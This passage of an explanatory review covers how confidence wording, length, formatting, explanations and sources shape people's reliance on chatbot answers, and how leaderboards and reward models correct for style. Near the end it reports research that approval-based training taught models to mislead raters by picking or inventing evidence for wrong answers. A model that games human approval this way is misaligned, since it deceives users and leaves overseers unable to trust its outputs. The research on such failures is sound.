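If people are 90% confident in a set of answers and only 60% of the answers are right, the calibration error for that set is 0.30. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration and the model's.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who always tells the two apart. The discrimination gap is the difference between people's AUC and the model's.

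Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If a model is right 55% of the time, a person who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In the invented example, the calibrated model's advantage comes from discrimination, since the user follows 95% of its right answers and only 40% of its wrong ones.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUC was about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing, while the models' own confidence had an AUC of about 0.75. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

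The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed these explanations to 179 new participants. Each question appeared with all three wordings, shown to different people, regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers set two confidence thresholds. For GPT-3.5, for example, they matched confidence up to 0.65 with "not sure", 0.65 to 0.75 with "somewhat sure", and anything higher with "sure". They then kept only the estimates from people who had seen the matching wording.

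| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

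Matched wording closed a third to two thirds of the discrimination gap, depending on the model. It also narrowed the calibration gap, and with GPT-4o people ended up better calibrated than the model's own probabilities.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were 0.203 for calibration error and 0.649 for AUC. Both are still better than with ordinary explanations, but the improvement is only a little over half as large.

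The matched explanations also differed in content. The researchers had prompted the model to explain why it was not sure, and it sometimes made up a reason. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, so they must move at the same velocity. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, but its short "not sure" explanation suggested that the carts might have different velocities. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite their original explanations to sound either more or less sure. This kept the reasoning much closer to the original, and the results were similar, so the expressions of confidence probably account for most of the improvement.

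Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, whatever level of certainty the explanations expressed. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version had about nine words, giving only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Confidence rose with each increase in length, but people could not tell right answers from wrong ones any better with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the nine-word versions (0.57). The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of padding. Readers with little knowledge of the subject mistakenly treated an explanation's length as a sign that the answer was right.

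In the multiple-choice experiments, people read the model's explanation and then gave their own answer. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers, but did not make their own more accurate. With GPT-3.5, participants got 51% right and the model 52%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to the participants' lack of specialist knowledge, since they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

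The invented example's advantage disappears in this case. Outside such an experiment, people usually have other options, such as searching the web or asking someone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Calibrated wording probably helps most when it leads people to a better source, and least when they have to decide on the spot about something they don't understand.

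### Uncertainty in parts of an answer

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so a single hedge at the start may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three displays that showed uncertainty at different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second group saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. A third group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. The fourth group saw no information about uncertainty.

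The shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the display increased people's trust without helping them tell which answers were right. A warm tone has much the same effect. One likely reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A word can have a low probability because the model could as easily have written "disease" as "illness", even if it would state the same fact either way. A false statement can also be made of predictable words, which leaves most of it unshaded and can make it look well supported.

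The diagram had a different effect. It left agreement unchanged, but people clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. The drop in searches seems to have come mostly from questions that the model had answered correctly, where searching less is a sensible way to save time. With the diagram, people searched in 15.7% of cases when the model was right and 33.9% when it was wrong, and the latter is close to the overall rate of 34.2% without the diagram.

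None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without them and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers. Some people couldn't answer the questions even when they tried. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

The result doesn't count strongly against calibrated displays, because the displays tested were not calibrated. The researchers deliberately used scores like those current systems might show, which are often too confident. The formats also differed in more than detail, since the diagram set out arguments for and against the answer, and these could have reassured people even without scores.

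### A number that sounds precise

A model can also state its confidence as a percentage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested whether this helps people use the answer. Participants answered ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning from facts about the world, and gave the probability that each answer was right. A payment rule gave them an incentive to report these probabilities honestly. They could then revise their answers. Some saw nothing new, some saw a language model's answer (from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1), and some saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence. The analysis included 1,161 people.

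| What people saw before revising | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% |
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% |
| The answer and stated confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% |

Seeing the model's answers made people more accurate. Adding the model's confidence did not clearly improve accuracy further, but it made people much surer of themselves. Compared with people who saw nothing new, overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) rose by 4.2 points in people who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points in those who also saw the model's stated confidence.

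GPT-4o's stated confidence was informative but misleading. When it gave its confidence as 100%, it was right about 80% of the time. When it gave 90%, which a reader would naturally take as strong support, it was right only about 54% of the time, according to the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to its answers. Answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% did not make people more accurate, but raised their overconfidence by about 16 points.

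A developer could correct much of this without changing the model's answers, by testing how often the model is right at each stated confidence level and showing that figure instead. GPT-4o's stated confidence of 90% would then appear as 54%. The experiment showed the harm of displaying inaccurate figures, but did not test the effect of corrected ones.

How much overconfidence matters depends on what the person does next. If they only need to pick yes or no, overconfidence does no harm in itself, and the model's answer is still a net benefit. But someone who feels 85% sure what a contract clause means, when they should be only 70% sure, may sign the contract without calling a lawyer they would otherwise have called. Sun and colleagues show with a mathematical model that the harm from such decisions can outweigh the gain in accuracy, especially when people's spending or effort responds strongly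 to how sure they feel.

The assumption in the opening example, that users do equally well on questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, is only roughly true. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without model answers got 77.9% of the questions right when the model was right and 64.7% when it was wrong, so people and the model found some of the same questions hard. Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between people's average confidence on a question and the models'. If people and models are unsure about different questions, each can help where the other is weak, provided the model's wording shows when it is unsure.

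### A firm recommendation

All these experiments asked people to answer questions in a single session. A trial in American clinics tested firm wording on a decision with lasting effects, whether to vaccinate children aged 11 or 12 against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers. *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of raising the subject with parents. In an announcement, the doctor or nurse says that the child is due for three vaccines, including HPV, and will get them at the end of the visit. In a conversation, they talk about the benefits of the vaccines and then ask what questions the parent has.

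The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinics to an hour of training in announcements, an hour of training in conversations, or no training. The state's vaccination registry recorded the results for 17,173 children. Over six months, the share of children who had started the vaccine rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the clinics trained in announcements than in the untrained clinics (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7). Training in conversations made no clear difference. Neither training had an effect on adolescents aged 13 to 17 or on the uptake of other vaccines.

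Malo, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training*, report that the announcement and conversation courses differed only in how staff opened the subject. Both taught staff to ask about a parent's main concern, acknowledge it and explain the science, so an announcement did not have to end the discussion. Parents' reactions to firm wording may not explain the whole effect. Staff who learned announcements found their method easier to use and were more likely to say it saved them time, so they may have raised the vaccine more consistently. The researchers also assigned clinics to groups before recruiting them, so clinics willing to learn announcements could have differed from the others.

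The increase was good for the children because the advice was right. National guidelines recommended the vaccine at this age, when the immune response is stronger and few children have been exposed to the virus, but only about half of American adolescents had received even one dose by 13. If doctors announced an unnecessary test in the same way, more patients would probably have that too.

Suppose that firm wording makes people equally more likely to follow right and wrong advice. Let q be the share of advice that is right, G the benefit of following right advice, and L the harm of following wrong advice. Firmness then helps on average if

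q × G > (1 − q) × L

The condition clearly holds for a well-tested vaccine, because q is close to 1. But when a chatbot answers questions about drug doses, L can be so large that firm wording does harm even if the great majority of answers are right. The vaccine trial counted vaccinations and did not test what the parents understood, so we can't conclude from it whether those who heard an announcement would have noticed wrong advice.

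## When does presentation please readers without helping them?

The best reason to distrust polished presentation is that people can feel they have learned from it when they haven't. In a 2013 experiment, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific idea (cited in Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019, *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*). The instructor spoke fluently in one video, but in the other avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly and haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more and rated the instructor higher, but they remembered no more than the others.

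Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the same pattern with online lectures, so the result doesn't depend on one pair of videos. A halting lecturer might still do harm over a whole term by driving students away, which a few minutes of video can't show.

Deslauriers and colleagues found a starker case, in which students preferred the class that taught them less. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes late in the term. One group had a lecture on the first topic and an active class on the second, and the other had the reverse. Everyone received the same slides, handouts, problems and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave the solution.

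At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. If test scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students in the active class did better than the average lecture student, while about seven in ten lecture students felt they had learned more than the average student in the active class.

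In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active class as disjointed compared with the lecture. Students who thought an instructor was effective felt that they had learned more, and by "effective" they mainly meant clear, organised and smooth. Once the researchers adjusted for how effective students thought the instructor was, the type of class made no difference to how much students felt they had learned.

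Students in the active physics lesson also got practice from trying problems, so the experiment doesn't show that a smooth explanation reduces learning. It shows only that choosing a lesson by students' ratings can mean choosing the one that taught them less. In other cases, the higher-rated lesson is also the more effective one. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 146 medical students, who scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after the active session and also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56 standard deviations. These students had already spent a year doing some of their learning in teams, and they discussed each multiple-choice question for only a minute or two before hearing the answer, so they probably struggled less than the physics students.

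### Why easy reading feels like understanding

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy or difficult a mental task feels. A blurred photograph, a whisper and an unpronounceable foreign word all have low fluency. Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan (2010), in *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)*, note that this feeling affects how true and familiar a statement seems and how confident people are.

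Clean print and a rehearsed delivery make material easier to follow, and readers may mistake that ease for a sign that they understand the material or that it is true. Ease is often a sensible clue. A pharmacist reads a drug label easily because she already knows what it means, and a student who finds a chapter easy to follow may well have understood it. But readers can't readily tell whether the ease comes from their own knowledge or from the presentation.

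The people who most need an explanation may be the worst at telling whether it worked. In the physics experiment, students' sense of how much they had learned matched their test scores better if they already knew more physics at the start. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that beginners, who have little else to go on, judge their learning by how smoothly the class went.

### Does harder text make people think?

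If ease makes people overconfident, a little difficulty might make them concentrate. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this by giving 28 people 90 seconds to learn seven facts about each of three invented alien species, such as its height, diet and eye colour. Some read the facts in large black Arial, and others in a smaller grey font that was harder to read. Fifteen minutes later, those who had read the grey font answered 86.5% of questions correctly, compared with 72.8% for those who had read the Arial.

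The researchers then changed the fonts in handouts and slides for 222 high school students, or blurred the handouts by moving the paper while copying it. Students with the harder materials scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on their ordinary tests. This classroom evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students, and one course contributed much of the gain. In regular physics, the gap was 1.55 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for a change of font. The other five courses had a simple average gap of about 0.24, and two classes can easily differ by that much for other reasons.

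The idea that hard-to-read fonts make people think more carefully came from a 2007 experiment in which 40 Princeton students attempted three puzzles. In one, they had to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but it is tempting to say 100. Students solved an average of 2.45 puzzles in a hard-to-read font and 1.90 in a normal one.

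*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Across all 7,367 participants, people solved an average of 1.42 puzzles with the hard font and 1.43 with the normal one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from 0.06 fewer puzzles to 0.05 more. The hard font made people slightly slower but no more accurate, and Meyer and colleagues found no benefit for more able people either.

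They also found a likely reason for the original result. Nearly all of the effect came from the widget puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the students with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance.

Meyer and colleagues tested reasoning, and they thought at the time that hard-to-read fonts might still help memory. Later evidence has mostly gone against that too. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, repeated the alien experiment three times with small changes and found no effect. Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, pooled 25 articles with 3,135 participants. Hard-to-read text had no overall effect on recall (−0.01 standard deviations), but it lowered people's estimates of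 how much they had learned by 0.43 standard deviations and increased the time they spent by 0.52.

Other researchers have criticised the methods of that meta-analysis, and the effect could still exist for some kinds of material. In *Challenging the notion of a general disfluency effect*, Beege, Mengelkamp and Nebel (2026) found no general benefit in two experiments with about 75 people each, but they did find one for simple material whose parts could be learned separately. However, Rummer and colleagues found no benefit with the facts about aliens, which are this kind of material.

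It is still worth writing clearly. If readers of bad print take longer and remember no more, good print gives them the same learning for less work, even if a test score doesn't reflect it. Students in the physics class put their extra effort into solving problems, whereas readers of a bad font put theirs into recognising letters. A writer can remove the second kind of work and keep the first, for example by explaining a dose limit plainly and then asking the patient whether someone who has taken six tablets since breakfast can take another. Some of the plainer medical texts described earlier also raised scores on factual questions, so a text can be both easy and informative, but a reader's sense of ease doesn't prove that a text is informative.

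### Convincing explanations

Chatbots usually add a fluent paragraph of supporting detail to their answers. The detail could help readers notice a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with claims written to fool people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false. One group of 16 saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) of why the claim was true or false.

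| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and they took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so people who copied its verdict would have done slightly better than those who read its explanations and decided for themselves. Si and colleagues also tried showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This made people less likely to accept wrong verdicts, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

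The comparison can't show how much the explanations contributed, because people who saw no explanation saw no verdict from ChatGPT either. A later experiment separated the two. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions.

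The researchers had GPT-4o argue for the right answer and for the wrong answer to each question, so the wrong explanations were as fluent as the right ones. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well Theta had justified its answer.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification rating, right | Justification rating, wrong |
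|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When people saw the answer alone, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones. This is because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants already tended to lean towards the wrong answer.

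When there were no sources, people rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as explanations of right ones, at 5.51 and 5.52 on average. A developer could tell from these ratings that people like explanations, but not which explanations had misled them.

Theta was right half the time, which is much worse than a current chatbot on questions like these. Let q be the share of answers that are right, R the rate at which people agree with right answers, and W the rate at which they agree with wrong ones. Since each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, and the share of questions people get right is

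q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

With q at 50%, sources alone do best, at 52.6%, followed by sources and explanations together (51.5%), explanations alone (47.7%) and the bare answer (44.5%). With q at 90%, sources and explanations together do best, at 74.2%, and explanations alone (72.1%) do better than sources alone (69.2%). These figures assume that people would treat a reliable chatbot as they treated Theta. They suggest that explanations are worth having when answers are usually right, even though explanations make wrong answers harder to reject.

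### Links and contradictions

Sources are content by the earlier test, since a reader can't work out a link from the answer, but a link that nobody opens is closer to decoration. Participants opened at least one link only 26% of the time when they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when there were none. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so these gaps don't measure the effect of clicking.

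Even when Theta was wrong, adding links to a bare answer raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Kim and colleagues used real links to mostly accurate pages. Broken or invented links might raise confidence just as much without helping anyone find the error, but the experiment did not test this.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were supposed to support. In the question about Brazil, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, so Brazil had only half of the continent's total. People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, some of the gap could come from the questions themselves, but several participants gave the contradiction about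 Brazil as their reason for disagreeing.

An editor who removed the contradiction but kept the wrong answer would make the explanation smoother and more harmful. Training a model on these ratings could have the same effect, because people rated the consistent explanations higher (5.59) than the contradictory ones (5.13). The model could raise its score by hiding the contradiction instead of correcting the answer.

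In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that training models to win approval can make them more convincing without making them more often right. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. After the training, people accepted wrong answers about the passages more often, by 24 percentage points, and wrong programs more often, by 18 points. The trained models sometimes picked out or invented evidence for a wrong answer, which is a change in content, not presentation. Their programs also became harder to read, so learning to win approval doesn't necessarily make a model clearer.

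Those models and the one that Si and colleagues tested are now old, and larger developers train their models differently. The later experiment with Theta shows why the risk remains when people do the rating, because without sources they gave similar average ratings to GPT-4o's explanations of wrong answers and right ones. It doesn't show how often current training makes models misleading.

### Telling help from persuasion

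An experimenter can test whether a presentation helps readers by applying it to both right and wrong answers. If readers then accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as they did with Theta's sources, the presentation has helped them judge. If they accept more of both, as with explanations or a warm tone, the benefit depends on how often the answers are right.

Accepting more of both doesn't prove that the presentation merely persuades, however. A clearer layout of the misprinted painkiller label described earlier could do more harm simply because more patients read it correctly. The experimenter should therefore also ask patients what limit the label gives. If more patients with the clear layout can report the number, the layout has improved their understanding, and the harm comes from the misprint. If they follow the label more often but can't report its contents any better, the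 layout has only made them more trusting.

The other check is whether the gain appears later, or in what people do. The redesigned court summons passes this check because more people came to court, even though the public found it no less confusing. The friendly chatbots in the month-long trial fail because people liked them more but were no healthier. The physics students took their test at the end of the class, so even that experiment doesn't show what they remembered weeks later. Theta's explanations might have taught people facts they could use again, or left them with false beliefs that outlasted the conversation. Asking the same people the same questions a week later, without the chatbot, would help show which.

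## How do alignment methods discount presentation?

Developers seldom see how answers affect readers, so in most debiasing methods they pick a feature that people or models seem to reward too much, such as length or bold type, and make it count for less.

Alignment methods discount presentation because training without the discount can make answers longer and more heavily formatted. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used three reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Google's Gemma 2 separately on each reward model's choices. Its answers to a standard set of questions became 16% to 26% longer, depending on the reward model. The average number of bold markers per answer rose from 14.8 to between 18.6 and 21.2.

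A reward model can score a longer answer higher even when it is false. In one example, two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short, plain and correct. The other is longer, begins with "Sure!", puts phrases in bold and includes an invented "autumn hormone". The reward model scored the false answer 0.016 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the false answer about a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but a developer who keeps only the top-scoring answer would train on it.

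Competition can also make length lose any value it had as a sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues recount that AlpacaEval at first made no correction for length, because people seemed to share the judge's preference for longer answers. Developers could then climb the leaderboard by making their models wordier. When Dubois and colleagues corrected for length, open models trained on preferences lost the most places.

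However, some reward models now have the opposite fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on correct answers to school maths problems, each written in a concise version (171 words on average) and a wordy one (477 words). An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised wordy answers and could choose a short wrong answer over a long right one. Developers therefore need to measure a reward model's bias before correcting it.

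### Style control on a leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each chatbot. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) published a second ranking that adjusts for the length of an answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists it contains.

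Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the calculation. Let β be a model's score. In the ordinary ranking, the log-odds that model A beats model B are β(A) − β(B). Style control adds a term for each feature:

log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in votes across the whole site. A regression estimates all the βs and γs together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by β alone. For length, the difference is relative:

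z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing an answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) with one of 20 gives a z of 0.33, while comparing one of 520 with one of 500 gives only 0.02.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and A's answers are always twice as long as B's but have the same formatting. A's log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the γ for length estimated from the site's votes is 0.9, length accounts for 0.30 of that 0.41. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of A's lead disappears.

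The regression can estimate γ because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their rival's, γ rises. This assumes that the longer answer isn't also better in substance, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right, but the regression attributes the win to length.

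The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the ranking. Length mattered much more than headers, bold type or lists.

Arena later tried adjusting for tone as well, which it calls sentiment control. It counted emojis and had a Gemini model sort chatbots' replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which fits the finding that people like friendly chatbots. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A rude reply to such a request does what the user wanted, but an adjustment for tone treats it the same as unrequested rudeness.

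Style control is still in use, though not everywhere. Gemini 3.5 Flash joined Arena's leaderboard in May 2026, and a staff member added it to the published style-controlled scores after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* lists style control among the methods of another leaderboard. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that Arena dropped style control from its ranking of chatbots with web search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. The changelog runs from July 2025 to late October 2026 and never mentions sentiment control, so sentiment control may have remained an experiment.

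In May 2026, Arena added a term to the same regression to correct for a bias towards the answer on the left of the screen. This is much safer than correcting for length, because length may have helped the reader. An answer's position can't make it more useful, so removing the effect of position removes only error.

### Confounder or mediator?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a similar regression on the choices of an LLM judge. For a tested model m, a baseline model b and an instruction x, it predicts

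log-odds that m wins = θ(m) − θ(b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × g(x)

The θ terms represent the models' general quality. In the length term, d is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation across instructions. Because tanh flattens out, making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. In the last term, g(x) is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψs determine how much that difficulty affects each model. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. The result estimates how often m would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

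Statisticians call this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect: the effect of one thing on another while a mediator stays at a fixed value. Replacing the baseline with the tested model can change the judge's preference by changing the length of the answers, and also in other ways, such as by getting more facts right. The total effect includes all of these. With Y for the judge's preference, the controlled direct effect is

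E[Y(m, equal length)] − E[Y(b, equal length)]

Li and colleagues call length a confounder, and Dubois and colleagues call it a confounder in some places and a mediator in others. By the definitions used earlier, length is a mediator, because the model determines how long an answer is.

Whether length is treated as a confounder or a mediator changes what the adjusted score means. If one chatbot happened to get easier questions, difficulty would be a confounder, and adjusting for it would give a better estimate of how the chatbots compare. Adjusting for a mediator, such as length, removes part of the real difference between them, so the adjusted score describes answers of a length that the model doesn't normally write. That can be useful to a developer who wants to compare what two models know and plans to set the length separately. Someone choosing a chatbot will get its answers at their usual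 length, so the total effect, which includes the effect of length, matters more to them, provided the ratings reflect what helps them.

Thoroughness does confound the relationship between length and preference. A thorough answer about painkillers might warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, which makes the answer both longer and better. An accurate estimate of the controlled direct effect would have to adjust for thoroughness, which neither regression measures. Both regressions therefore remove some of the credit for the warning along with the credit for padding.

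The correction makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. In the earlier example, asking GPT-4 for detail instead of concision raised its win rate by 41 points. With length control, the same change raises it by only 10 points, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, whose gap shrank only from 15 points (9.2% to 24.4%) to 12 (18.2% to 30.3%). Claude may have left out useful content when asked to be brief, and a correction for length shouldn't remove the penalty for that.

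Length control also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues used the Arena as a stand-in for human judgement, and people's votes there also reflect length. The closer match suggests that length had affected the judge's ratings more than people's votes, but it doesn't show that the extra length was useless to people.

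A regression of this kind also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model's losses then appeared to be due only to its short answers, so length control raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much of a loss the regression could attribute to length reduced this to 12.2%.

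### Length penalties

Leaderboards only compare finished models. To change what a model learns, a developer has to change the reward. The simplest way is to subtract an amount for each character:

adjusted reward = r(x) − α × |x|

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for answer x, |x| is its length in characters, and α is the penalty per character. Shinoda and colleagues tested an α of 0.001, a value from earlier work. At that value, an answer with 500 extra characters loses half a point, which lowers an even chance of winning to 38%.

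The penalty deducts the same amount for every extra character, even though a question about the side effects of a drug may need a longer answer than one about the capital of France. α also has to match the scale of the reward model's scores. One reward model's scores may range over 20 points and another's over two, so the same penalty can be trivial for the first and overwhelming for the second.

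Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the choices of a reward model called GRM, with and without the penalty. They then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval.

| Trained model | Length penalty | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
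| Gemma 2 9B | No | 58.8% | 57.2% | 1,779 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 61.5% | 50.0% | 1,400 |

With the penalty, both models scored better on one measure and worse on the other. Which measure to believe depends on whether the missing text would have helped readers. Both models also wrote shorter answers than they had before any of this training (1,968 characters for Llama and 1,507 for Gemma).

The penalty was too strong for GRM. Among pairs of answers that differed in length, GRM preferred the longer one in 55% of pairs without the penalty and 26% with it, so a slight preference for long answers became a strong preference for short ones. For a second reward model, FsfairX, the share fell from 63% to 41%.

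A more flexible method, locally weighted regression, estimates how a reward model's scores tend to change with length and subtracts that amount. This adapts the correction to the reward model, and it left GRM's preference almost unchanged (53%). But it moved FsfairX's preference to 42%, about as far as the fixed penalty did. The method assumes that a score is the sum of true quality and an amount that depends only on length, so if longer answers are better on average, it subtracts that difference in quality too.

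### Training on altered answers

A developer can also try to train the reward model not to favor answers for having a particular feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues first measured how reward models and people respond to the five features described earlier: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

When a language model adds lists to an answer, it may also improve the wording, so comparing the new version with the original would mix the two effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as lists and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Both should share any general polish from rewriting. The paper gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, because models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, which would be surprising if both versions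 had the same structure.

They made such pairs for 100 questions per feature, and for each pair took the majority choice of three people. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the majority of people. The two measures are then

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

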